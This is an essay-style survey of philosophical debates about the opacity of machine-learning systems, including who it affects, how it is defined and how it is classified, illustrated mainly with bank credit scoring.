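# Whether the opacity of automated systems affects people other than their creators

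## Opaque systems, the people around them and the question in dispute

An automated system is opaque to a person when that person cannot tell why the system does what it does or how it works. People most often complain of opacity in systems built with machine learning, which now help decide who gets a loan, who gets bail and which treatment a doctor recommends. Opacity is obviously a problem for engineers who have to repair and improve such a system. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a problem for anyone else. Some doubt that it stops the staff who use a system, the officials who check it or the people whose cases it scores from doing anything they need to do. Others reply that each of these groups lacks different knowledge and faces different problems.

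### How a machine-learning system gets its parameters

In a traditional program for assessing loans, a programmer chooses the rules, such as subtracting points for a missed payment and refusing anyone below a certain total. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that such a program can still baffle its author, because simple rules may interact in ways nobody foresaw. In machine learning, nobody chooses the individual rules. According to Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers choose the general form of the system, the learning algorithm, and the data or other environment it learns from. They do not normally choose the parameters, the numbers that fix how much each quantity counts in the calculation.

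A system that estimates the risk of lending to a given applicant shows how this goes. The bank has records of past applicants: their income, age and home address, and whether they repaid on time. In one of the simplest designs, logistic regression, the system multiplies each item (coded as a number) by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum z into a probability of default p:

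z = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × age + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start the weights are arbitrary and the estimates are poor. The learning algorithm compares the estimates with what past applicants did and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the estimates more accurate. It repeats this over the records until the estimates stop improving. Nobody set the final weights by hand, but in this design anyone with access can read them. If w₁ is negative, a higher income lowers the estimated risk, and the size of w₁ gives the strength of the effect.

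A deep neural network contains many more weights, arranged in layers. Many small units each take in income, combine it with the other inputs, apply a nonlinear function and pass the result to further units, which do the same. No single weight now determines the effect of income. The effect of an extra thousand a year depends on the applicant's age, address and everything else in the file, and it may raise the estimate for one applicant and lower it for another.

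Developers can usually see a network's weights, as Zednik notes, but they are often the first to ask for an explanation. They cannot tell from a list of a million numbers how the numbers work together on a particular input. The weights may even be the wrong place to look, since many networks form internal representations of abstract features that do not correspond to individual weights, and knowing those representations would explain more. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a network in effect works out its own method of deciding, so nobody knows in advance which rules it will apply to new information, and the developer knows no more about this than the operator. They add that large teams build commercial systems over long periods, and an overall understanding of how a system came to be as it is may be lost when people leave. In credit, a model's own developers may therefore struggle to explain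 a particular decision, as de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso write in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*.

Models other than neural networks can be opaque too. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting was by far the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. A person can read any one tree in a minute but can hardly follow the sum of several hundred. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes for bank supervisors a further complication with large language models, which pick each next word partly by a random draw, so the same input can produce different outputs.

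Lenders accept all this because complex models often predict better. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, built several models from 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Each model was scored on the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Logistic regression scored 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, a real but not huge gain. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. All but one of their banks used some form of AI in credit and risk decisions, and 63% of the leaders said they would accept a black box, a model that shows little or nothing of how it decides, if it outperformed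 an explainable one.

### Six roles around one system

Zednik adopts a list of who a system might be opaque to from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018). The paper distinguishes six roles that a person or organisation can have in relation to a machine-learning system, and a loan application is one of its illustrations.

| Role | What the person or organisation does | At the bank |
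|---|---|---|
| Creator | Designs, builds, maintains or owns the system | The bank and its engineers, or an outside software firm |
| Operator | Enters inputs and receives outputs | The employee at the counter who types in the application |
| Executor | Makes decisions that the output informs | More senior staff, often in a back office |
| Decision-subject | Lives with the decision | The loan applicant |
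| Data-subject | Appears, knowingly or not, in the training data | Earlier applicants, and anyone else whose data the bank obtained |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | Staff of the financial regulator or the ombudsman |

Everyone in the table is a stakeholder. Operators and executors together are the system's users.

The line between operator and executor can be hard to draw. When the employee at the counter turns down an applicant, the applicant may think that employee made the decision. Tomsett and colleagues count the senior staff as the executors, because they decided in advance what should follow from a given score and the employee only passes on the result. The same reasoning helps when no human looks at the individual case. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), a tenth of the respondents in the survey of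 banking leaders said that their banks already let AI make credit or risk decisions autonomously. Somebody at those banks still chose the cut-off, and that person seems the natural executor, though Tomsett and colleagues allow that machines could take over some of the roles. They could not fully agree on who the executor is in medicine, where the doctor chooses which options to put forward on the system's advice but the patient decides on the treatment.

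Every system has creators, operators and executors, but it has data-subjects only if its training data were personal, and examiners only when somebody is inspecting it. One person can also hold several of the six roles. A driver who plans a route on a phone is operator, executor and decision-subject, and a judge who consults a risk score before a bail hearing may both enter the data and make the decision. At the bank, a customer who repaid one loan and now applies for another is both a data-subject and a decision-subject. An engineer who helped build the bank's system may later apply for a mortgage through it, and would then be both a creator and a decision-subject.

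The people other than creators whom opacity may affect include many banks as well as their customers. A bank that builds its own system is both creator and user, but one that buys a system may know little more about its internal workings than its customers do. Buying from outside is becoming more common. The Bank of England found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 34% claimed complete understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they understood them only partly. According to the survey, this was largely because of models from outside suppliers.

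### Opacity and hindrance

The statement that opacity "affects" someone can mean that they lack knowledge that matters for explaining what the system does, which is roughly how the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity. It can also mean that this lack of knowledge stops them from doing something they need or are entitled to do. Arguments about opacity often shift misleadingly from one meaning to the other.

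Many things are opaque to people without hindering them. Zerilli and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that small children readily learn to work a video recorder with no idea of what goes on inside. They know what will happen when they press the buttons, which is all they need to watch a film. An employee at the bank's counter may likewise enter applications correctly all day without having heard of the system's weights.

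However, lacking other knowledge would hinder the same employee. Zednik imagines one who does not know that the system expects dates of birth with the year first, and so enters them backwards and gets meaningless scores. A back-office colleague who does not know that an output of 0.794 stands for a fairly high risk cannot make a sensible decision with it. Neither needs to know how the system works internally for these tasks. Whether opacity hinders someone therefore depends on which facts they lack and what they are trying to do, which simply calling the system opaque to them does not specify.

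Opacity cannot hinder a person to whom the system is fully transparent, though other obstacles may. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because her income is below a published threshold. She knows the reason and exactly how the system applied the threshold, but the bank has no appeals procedure. She cannot contest the decision, and a better explanation would not help her.

The surveys need reading with this in mind. A firm that reports only a partial understanding of its AI has reported opacity. It has not reported that anyone there worked worse because of it. The bankers who would accept a black box do not show that opacity is harmless either. At most they show that these executives expect the gain in performance to outweigh whatever trouble the opacity brings to their own institutions, and nobody put the question to their loan applicants. (Two companies with AI products to sell, SAS and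 Microsoft, sponsored that survey, as EconoTimes notes.)

What counts as a hindrance also depends on a person's role. It is fairly easy to test whether opacity hinders the employee at the counter, because the bank has given that employee a job and one can check whether it gets done. A decision-subject is anyone affected by a decision, and has no job to check. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that decision-subjects want to know the reason for a decision out of curiosity, to challenge it, or to change it, for instance by behaving in ways that earn a lower risk score. But wanting to know the reason does not entitle them to it, and the lender may have grounds for withholding it if it fears that applicants will game the system. Showing that opacity hinders applicants therefore requires saying what they are entitled to do, which is a moral and legal question that facts about neural networks cannot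 settle.

One person's ignorance may also harm someone else. In Alcarva's comparison, no model received sensitive attributes as inputs. Even so, a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group got favourable outcomes at only 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group under logistic regression, and 0.58 times under the neural network. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal, so the pattern is visible only to someone who can compare outcomes across thousands of applications, such as an examiner. If the examiner misses it, the applicants bear the loss. These ratios were calculated by comparing outcomes, without tracing the network's weights.

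### What the two sides say

The central exchange took place in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Zerilli and colleagues, a group of philosophers, a computer scientist and a lawyer then at the University of Otago, declare themselves "sceptical of concerns over the opacity of algorithmic decision tools". They argue that people accept ordinary reasons from human decision-makers and should not demand the internal workings from machines. They do not deny that the systems are opaque, and they favour a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they dispute what form the explanation should take. Zednik replies in a footnote, citing their paper as an example of commentators who deny that opacity prevents stakeholders other than creators from fulfilling their roles. Zednik objects that these commentators "fail to recognize the diversity of stakeholders", each of whom, on Zednik's account,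 needs a different kind of knowledge. The footnote contains no quotation in which Zerilli and colleagues make this denial, and other readers have found a different argument in their paper. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, takes its main premise to be that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, a claim that does not mention roles.

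## What it is for a system to be opaque to someone

Philosophers debated opacity in computer simulations before they debated it in machine learning. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) was a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulations raised hardly any new philosophical questions. Humphreys argued that simulations were new in at least one way, because a computer gets from a model to a forecast in so many steps, and so quickly, that no human can examine them all. The paper's definition of opacity became the starting point for most later work, including Zednik's.

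### The definition, part by part

Humphreys treats opacity as a relation between a process, an agent X and a time t. Slightly reworded, the definition runs:

> A process is opaque to X at t if and only if it has at least one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.

A single gap in X's knowledge is therefore enough to make a system opaque to X. In a footnote, Humphreys leaves readers to work out definitions of partial and full opacity.

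The definition is about processes, and one machine-learning system involves several. In a lender's system, one process set the weights during training, and another turns each application into a score. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even designers with full access to the training may not understand how the network learned. Zednik replaces "process" with "system" when he quotes the definition, which is fine as long as it is clear which process someone is trying to explain.

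Because the definition mentions an agent, a system is opaque only relative to someone, such as a clerk or a regulator. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that agents matter in two ways. Individuals differ in what they know and want to find out, and kinds of agent differ in how much information they can process.

Whether a process is opaque to someone depends on the time, because people learn. Frigg and Reiss imagined mathematicians finding exact solutions to equations that now require simulation. Humphreys answers that the path from the model to its application would then stop being opaque, although the equations would not have changed. Schliesser (2026) adds a deadline in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, where a process is opaque if the person responsible cannot follow its steps in time. An explanation for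 a refused mortgage is of little use to the applicant if it comes after someone else has bought the house.

The word "know" is unclear here. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, asks whether X has to know that an element exists, what it does, what goes in and comes out, or whether its result is correct. A bank's engineer may know that a certain unit exists in a network, and what number it produced for a given application, without knowing what the unit contributes.

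The hardest phrase to interpret is "epistemically relevant". Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to include. Beisbart sees a dilemma in applying the phrase to simulations. If a simulation is described as a handful of large calculations, they all seem relevant, but a scientist can know all their results, so the simulation is not opaque. If it is described as a vast number of single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant.

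### When nobody could check the steps

Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. X may still be able to know each element individually. For example, a person can check any one multiplication in a large neural network by hand, but nobody can check all of them.

It is logically possible for a person to check a trillion steps, so Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take "impossible" to mean impossible for a human with finite time, space and mental capacity. Suppose a network with a million weights performs a million multiplications each time it is applied, and a person can do one every ten seconds. Checking one application would take nearly a year of eight-hour days. With a billion weights, it would take about 950 years.

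No individual could follow all the steps of the larger network. A clerk with a queue at the counter could not follow those of the smaller one either, but a court could in theory pay a team to do so. Schliesser leaves open whether opacity comes from physical reality or only from a judgment that following the steps would take too many resources, and it is hard to say which applies to a network of this size. Zednik adds that better analytic tools let people use their limited time more efficiently, so what is impossible today may become possible.

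In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Julian Newman denies that opacity is essential to simulations and blames it on developers who neglect good software engineering. Well-built software is divided into modules, which make errors easier to find and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides information on purpose, so that programmers can ignore what happens at lower levels. Newman's remedy suits code that people write, but nobody writes the internal parts of a trained network, so developers cannot simply decide to make them modular.

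Durán and Formanek also give their own version of the definition. They treat a computation as an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, and replace "epistemically relevant elements" with the steps of this justification. The process is transparent to X only if X can access every step and survey them all, which means checking them in a finite time. In their example, a programmer who understands a processor's circuits writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world". Its execution is not opaque to her, because she can justify each step. She does not have to re-examine every half-adder (a circuit that adds two binary digits), because she already knows how one works.

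They call a process opaque when X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Taken literally, this definition requires both failures, so a network would not be opaque to a developer who can see every weight but cannot survey the calculation. Their discussion suggests that either failure is enough, so the "and" should be "or".

Beisbart grants that the repaired definition avoids the dilemma about large and small elements, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. But such a check would show only that a risk score of 0.794 follows from the application and the weights, which a refused applicant rarely doubts. It would not show that she is a bad risk, or which facts about her raised the score. Beisbart objects that Durán and Formanek have only redescribed the familiar problem of verification, or making sure that the computer solved its equations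 correctly.

### Relevance as a matter of explanation

Zednik ties relevance to explanation instead. An element may be a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a passing state of the system. It is epistemically relevant to an agent who can cite it to explain another element or the output. Zednik's wording also requires that the agent already know the element. This cannot be quite right, because then nobody could fail to know a relevant element, and opacity would be impossible. The sensible reading is that an element is relevant to an agent who could cite it once they knew it.

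Zednik deliberately leaves the meaning of "explain" open. One can explain what a computer does in terms of the magnetisation of its hardware, the strings of ones and zeros it manipulates, or the goal that such a string represents. Zednik considers all these explanations legitimate but does not expect them to be equally useful to everyone.

This is why the same system can be opaque to one person and transparent to another. Suppose a bank prints the weights of a logistic regression on a sheet of paper. An engineer sees that the weight for income is negative and can explain why a low income raised the estimated risk. An applicant who doesn't know what a regression is can't cite anything on the sheet to explain why the bank refused her. If the bank tells her that the main reason was her low income, she can explain the refusal, but an engineer who had only that sentence could not repair the system.

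In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine report that neuroscientists who study vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based programs, because the networks work more like a brain. They also imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease. She would probably find a simple decision tree as opaque as a deep network, since neither reveals the mechanism. This second example stretches the meaning of "opaque". The biologist can follow the tree from top to bottom and say exactly why it made its prediction, but she cannot explain the disease. Her problem, which Facchini and Termine name separately as "link opacity", matters in science, but it is not ignorance about the system.

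### Opacity as a property of the system

Many computer scientists speak of opacity as a property of the machine, regardless of who is looking at it. Facchini and Termine call this the "received view" of the technical literature. On this view, neural networks are black boxes because they are complex and do not work with symbols that people can read, while linear models, sets of rules and decision trees are transparent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) quotes Kempt's similar definition of opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine".

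If checking one output takes 950 years, a professor of computer science is hardly better placed to do it than the applicant. When everyone faces the same limit, specifying to whom the system is opaque seems to add nothing. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from agents' limitations at all, and that accounts built on those limitations cannot explain it.

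Stein and Raidl point out that small differences in a network's starting weights can lead to very different results, that every update changes the network that the next update starts from, and that the outcome is sensitive to the training data. They argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. Greif argues that the problem goes deeper than complexity, because computers use the same elementary operations whatever they model, much as English uses the same letters whatever the subject. Someone could therefore understand every operation and still not see what the model represents.

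Still, a limit that all people share is a limit of those people rather than of the system. A two-tonne rock is too heavy for any person to lift, but a crane can lift it. The rock weighs the same in either case, so whether it is too heavy depends on the lifter. Similarly, a network has a certain number of steps, but whether there are too many to follow depends on who is trying to follow them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a paper on the use of such methods in astronomy, attributes opacity to complexity but measures complexity against what a human can follow. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, likewise treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system.

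Beisbart proposes a compromise in which opacity is a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, and comes in degrees. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. This definition is useful for comparing methods, since one can say that neural networks are generally more opaque than regressions without specifying to whom. It is less useful for finding out whom opacity affects, because it counts only the difficulties of average scientists.

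### Four hard cases

Whether a system is opaque to someone depends on which of its elements are relevant. For example, somebody who knows no electronics multiplies 37 by 48 on a pocket calculator and gets 1,776. The calculator is opaque to her if the relevant elements are the states of its circuits, but transparent if they are steps in arithmetic, because she can do the long multiplication on paper and explain the answer. Her explanation assumes that the circuits work as they should. Beisbart allows for this, since any explanation in terms of computations needs that premise.

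Suppose a lender scores applicants with a three-term formula and locks it in a safe. On the received view this system is transparent, since anyone could follow the formula in a minute, but the applicants have no idea why they got their scores. Humphreys' definition gives the better answer, that the system is opaque to the applicants but not to the lender, and not essentially opaque to anyone, because the lender could open the safe. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", where the institution could find out the reasons but may tell the customer only that the system has decided. Beisbart's standard handles the case badly. Beisbart notes that laypeople will also fail to understand whatever competent scientists can't, but the reverse does not hold, since whoever set up this formula understands it easily and the applicants still can't explain their scores.

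A different applicant gets her loan and does not care how the system made the score. Beisbart warns that if relevance depends on an agent's own projects, many processes will count as not opaque to her just because she has no interest in their elements. Oddly, the system would then become opaque to this applicant if the bank refused her next application and she became curious, even though neither the system nor her knowledge of it had changed. Zednik's account can avoid this result, because it makes relevance depend on what a person could cite in an explanation, and she could cite the reasons for the score whether or not she wants them. Her indifference may show that the opacity does not bother her, but the system is still opaque to her.

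The last case is an expert who knows every parameter and still cannot explain an output. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable exceeded 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next, but she may not see that the first fact is part of the reason for the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the values had been different. Beisbart concludes that transparency requires understanding as well as knowledge of the elements.

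A defender of the original definition could reply that Susan does lack knowledge of relevant elements, because the connections between the steps are relevant too. Zednik already counts a network's high-level representations, as well as its parameters, as relevant elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys later described deep networks as having "representational opacity", and gives the example of features that a network constructs and that may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. But this reply saves the definition only by adding whatever the expert turns out to be missing to the relevant elements. Beisbart's version is more natural, since being able to say what would happen under different conditions looks more like a skill than like knowledge of another element.

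Susan could also rerun the simulation with a changed value. Beisbart answers that this takes a lot of computing time, and cites a climate model that needed about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. That answer is much weaker for a loan system, which can rescore an altered application almost immediately. Applicants usually aren't allowed to query the system, but anyone who is can find out whether an extra thousand a year in income would have changed a particular result, even if nobody can say in general how income affects the score.

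### If everything is opaque to nearly everyone

The calculator example raises a general objection. If any missing piece of knowledge counts, nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone, and calling a bank's system opaque doesn't distinguish it from other systems. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, accept something close to this. They call an algorithm opaque to an agent who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. A face-recognition program is then opaque to a user who doesn't know which images its makers trained it on, or what a convolution is. They conclude that the vast majority of algorithms people deal with every day are opaque.

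Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, apply the same definition to a program that picks out photographs of dogs. A user submits a picture of a cat, and the program labels it a dog. Because she disbelieves the output, they count the program as opaque to her. But if she knows that the program gives most weight to the shape of the head and that this cat has a dog-like head, she can explain the mistake. A definition that treats disbelieving an output as the same as being unable to explain it makes opacity seem even more common than it is.

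The obvious remedy is to say what the knowledge is for. Beisbart complains that making opacity depend on the agent's projects turns it into "a matter of arbitrary interests", but relies on a purpose too. That purpose is the primary goal of running a simulation, which is to learn how the model behaves. Scientists who run a simulation share that goal, but the people involved in a loan system have different goals. The bank wants to predict defaults, and the applicant wants to know why it turned her down.

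The definition works better if it specifies the question a person is trying to answer, rather than requiring them to know every relevant element. A system is then opaque to a person X at time t, with respect to a question, if X does not know or understand enough at t to answer it. The calculator's owner can explain why the answer is 1,776 but not how the circuits produce it. We can choose any question, but whether she can answer it is a matter of fact.

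A person can know what question she wants answered about a system without knowing which facts would answer it. Müller mentions the frame problem, a puzzle in philosophy and AI about how to tell in advance which knowledge will be relevant. An applicant who asks why she was refused may never guess that the time of day she applied affected her score. People can therefore be wrong about whether a system is opaque to them, and surveying them may not reveal that it is.

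Defining opacity relative to a purpose can also quietly settle the dispute. Zednik says that every stakeholder needs knowledge of the appropriate elements to perform their role, so opacity, as a lack of that knowledge, prevents every kind of stakeholder from performing it. If "appropriate" means "needed for the role", then anyone to whom the system is opaque lacks something they need by definition, and a sceptic who denies that opacity hinders users or applicants contradicts himself. The sceptic can also win by definition. If only the internal workings count as relevant, then a clerk who enters data correctly without knowing the weights shows that opacity does not hinder clerks, whatever else the clerk may be unable to explain.

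Neither side needs the trick if the question is about explaining what the system does and hindrance is treated separately. If an applicant cannot answer "How did the network calculate my score?", the system is opaque to her in that respect. This leaves open whether she needs the answer or has a right to it.

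## The different ways in which a system can be opaque

Suppose an applicant cannot explain why a bank's system gave her a bad score. The bank may be keeping its formula from her, or she may have the formula and be unable to read it. Or the bank's own engineers may be unable to explain the score either. These situations call for different remedies and leave different people ignorant, so philosophers and computer scientists have tried to classify opacity. Their schemes mostly do not compete, because they use different criteria. Some sort opacity by why a person lacks knowledge, others by what the person does not know, and one by who could find it out.

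### Why someone lacks the knowledge

*How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three causes of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. Opacity can come from secrecy, technical illiteracy, or machine learning itself.

Secrecy means that a company or state agency deliberately hides how its system works. A blog post about the article, Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), gives two common reasons for secrecy. If a lender published its formula, competitors would have it, and applicants could tailor their applications to it.

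Technical illiteracy can make a system opaque without anyone intending it. The information is available, but only people with the right training can understand it. If every bank published its source code, most customers could not read it.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity arises from the characteristics of machine learning and the scale at which it has to operate to be useful. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Burrell, who attributes it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Training a network does not favour rules that a person could follow, so the bank's engineers can inspect every weight and still not know why an applicant scored 0.794.

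Burrell sorts opacity by cause because different causes need different solutions, some technical and some not. The Philosophical Disquisitions post suggests that legislators could relax secrecy laws or appoint auditors to inspect systems on the public's behalf, much as regulators inspect medicines. It also suggests that schools could teach programming and specialist journalists could explain systems to everyone else. None of these measures helps with a network that even its makers cannot understand. According to the post, the only solution in that case is to redesign the system.

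In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) also sort opacity by cause, but list eight sources. They call a source architectural if it lies in the structure of the system, analytical if people lack the means to analyse the system, and socio-technical if it comes from the social arrangements around the system.

| Group | Source | How it might arise at the bank |
|---|---|---|
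| Architectural | Complexity | The network has a million weights, and the effect of each depends on the others |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | The network relies on a pattern in the applications for which people have no concept |
| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | The applicant has never heard of a regression |
| Analytical | Missing tools | The engineers have no software that shows which inputs mattered |
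| Analytical | Lacking resources | The software exists, but running it on every application would cost too much |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | An engineer relies on a colleague's fraud check that she is not qualified to assess |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | The last person who understood the code that reads account records has retired |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | The bank keeps its formula secret |

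This list includes all three of Burrell's forms. Some of the additions show that a system can be opaque to its makers without any machine learning. Mann and colleagues mention COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still use. Its last generation of programmers is retiring, and few universities teach it. A bank that runs on old COBOL code may no longer employ anyone who understands its system, even though somebody once wrote and understood every line.

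The groups overlap, as Mann and colleagues admit. Complexity is only a problem because human minds are limited, so it could count as analytical, and lost knowledge is a kind of missing knowledge. The list is probably more useful as a set of questions. Mann and colleagues suggest asking first whether somebody is concealing the system, and then whether the relevant experts also find it opaque. If the experts understand it, laypeople most likely lack skills, knowledge or tools. If they don't, the cause is something that affects experts too, such as complexity or dependence on colleagues.

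Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, distinguish only two kinds of opacity. Opacity is "accidental" if it comes from avoidable conditions such as poor documentation, a badly designed interface or institutional secrecy, and "per se" if it comes from the complexity of the model. They imagine a welfare agency that sends automated rejections without reasons. After an audit, the agency adds specific reasons for each denial and a way to appeal, which makes the decisions intelligible even though the system is as complex as before. The accidental category is too broad to guide a remedy. An agency that forgot to write documentation will probably accept help in writing it, but a lender that hides its formula to protect its profits may disclose it only under a court order.

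### What the person does not know

Unlike these schemes, Creel's specifies which facts are missing. It distinguishes transparency about an algorithm, about the code that carries it out, and about a particular run of that code. Each kind of transparency has a matching kind of opacity.

A system is functionally opaque to someone who does not know its algorithm, meaning the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Creel points out in a footnote that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. The bank's engineers chose the learning algorithm and know it well, but they do not know the rule it produced for scoring applicants.

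Structural opacity is ignorance of how the code carries out the algorithm. The bank's documentation might describe a simple weighted sum, while the program that computes it has grown over fifteen years and nobody can say how all its parts interact. Creel describes a case from cosmology in which scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors nobody in the field had noticed.

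Run opacity is ignorance of what happened on a particular run of a program, including what happened with the data and hardware. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, corrupting the data even though the algorithm and code are correct. At the bank, the system might have read an empty income field as zero. An applicant who learned this would know why she was refused without learning anything about the algorithm or the code.

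Creel also treats skewed data as a form of run opacity. Some courts use scores that estimate the risk of reoffending from the number of prior arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, the scores will carry that bias, and nobody can discover it by reading the algorithm or the code. The point is important, but the example doesn't fit run opacity well, since the same skew affects every defendant's score and not just one run.

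According to Creel, a system can be transparent in one way but not in another. Given a small network's weights and an input, a person can work through every step and get the right output without knowing what general rule the network follows.

Facchini and Termine object that Creel and Burrell both concentrate on the inner workings of systems. The objection is fairer to Creel than to Burrell, since Burrell also discusses secrecy and illiteracy, which are not inner workings. Facchini and Termine distinguish access opacity, semantic opacity and link opacity.

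Access opacity covers most of what other authors mean by "opacity". A system is opaque to a person in this sense when they cannot locate the elements that matter for explaining, predicting or controlling it, or cannot tell what role those elements play. Facchini and Termine apply the idea separately to the training data, the learning procedure and the finished model, so skewed data fits more naturally into their scheme. The training data can be hard to know because the developers withhold it, because there is too much of it to check, or because the system learned in an open environment such as the web. Developers may also have converted the data into a numerical form that nobody can read or convert back. The factors that limit access are Burrell's three causes: the developers' policies, the person's background knowledge and the system's complexity. The two schemes are therefore compatible,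 since Burrell's causes explain how access opacity arises.

Semantic opacity concerns meaning. An engineer may be able to locate a unit in the bank's network and say which other units it feeds, but not know what its value of 0.6 represents. Facchini and Termine call this content opacity. They use the term inferential opacity for cases where someone cannot understand the steps from one piece of information to the next as reasoning. Both are common in networks because the learning algorithm sets the weights only to reduce errors, and nothing guarantees that the weights stand for anything.

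The biologist who can read a decision tree but learns nothing from it about how mutations cause disease faces link opacity. Facchini and Termine divide link opacity according to whether a model fails to reveal causes, mechanisms or laws. For causes, they follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguish what to expect when we observe something from what would happen if we did it. Suppose the bank's system has learned that people who moved house recently are more likely to default. The bank can then expect a higher risk of default when it sees a recent move on an application, but no one can tell from this pattern whether staying put would make a given person better able to repay.

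That gap can matter to an applicant. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had moved less often, she learns how to raise her score but not how to become a safer borrower. But the knowledge she still lacks is about borrowing, not about the system.

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity, which Greif discusses. How-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned from them. The bank's engineers may understand the training procedure reasonably well without realising that the network has learned to spot people whose wages arrive on irregular dates. They could also discover this by testing made-up applications and still be unable to reconstruct how the training produced it.

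Other authors have tried to match Boge's terms to their own, with mixed success. Greif pairs what-opacity with link opacity, because both concern the relation between a model and the world. But engineers who know that the network detects irregular wages know what it has learned, even though they may have no idea why people with irregular wages default. What-opacity therefore seems closer to semantic opacity. Herrera and Calderón relate the opacity of training to what they call accidental opacity, but a large network's training would be hard to follow even if the bank documented everything and hid nothing.

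Facchini and Termine treat link opacity as logically independent of the other kinds. Mann and colleagues disagree, and leave it out of their list of sources of opacity because they think it results from complexity and foreign representation combined. The biologist's decision tree counts against this view, because it is small and uses ordinary concepts, so it has neither feature, but it still does not explain the disease.

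*Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, uses a broader idea of transparency. Information transparency includes knowing about a system's algorithms and training data. Material transparency covers things such as the energy a system uses and the labour that goes into it, and transformational transparency covers how using the system changes people. For example, a loan officer who has relied on scores for years may no longer be able to judge an application without one, and may not have noticed. It is reasonable to want to know these things about a system, but none of them explains why it gave an applicant her score.

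Andrada and colleagues also discuss a sense of "transparent" that can conflict with making a system's workings visible. Philosophers of technology call a tool transparent when its user can attend to the task and forget about the tool. A well-designed input form at the bank's counter is transparent in this sense partly because it hides everything else, so a bank that promises its staff a "transparent" system may mean one that shows them less. Mann and colleagues mention this kind of hiding as a benevolent form of concealment.

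### Who could find out

Müller's three kinds of opacity differ in who could remove them. The institution that uses the system could remove shallow opacity, as when a formula is locked in a safe, by giving its reasons. Under standard opacity, the institution's own experts do not know the reasons either. No expert could remove deep opacity.

Müller describes standard opacity inconsistently. In one passage it concerns what experts can know "even after research", which suggests that research may not help. A little later, it is something "the expert analyst can overcome". Read charitably, Müller probably means that experts do not understand these systems now and that their chances of understanding them later vary from case to case. Better tools may let experts explain a network they cannot explain today, which is also why Mann and colleagues list missing tools as a source of opacity.

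Müller uses "deep opacity" to mean that nobody can know everything a set of data might reveal. The name misleadingly suggests a network so large that no human could ever follow it, which Humphreys called essential opacity. The bank's account records may look harmless today, but someone might later use a new method, or combine them with other records, to find out which customers were ill. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in databases that seemed anonymous enough to publish. Müller concludes that people cannot give informed consent to such uses of their data.

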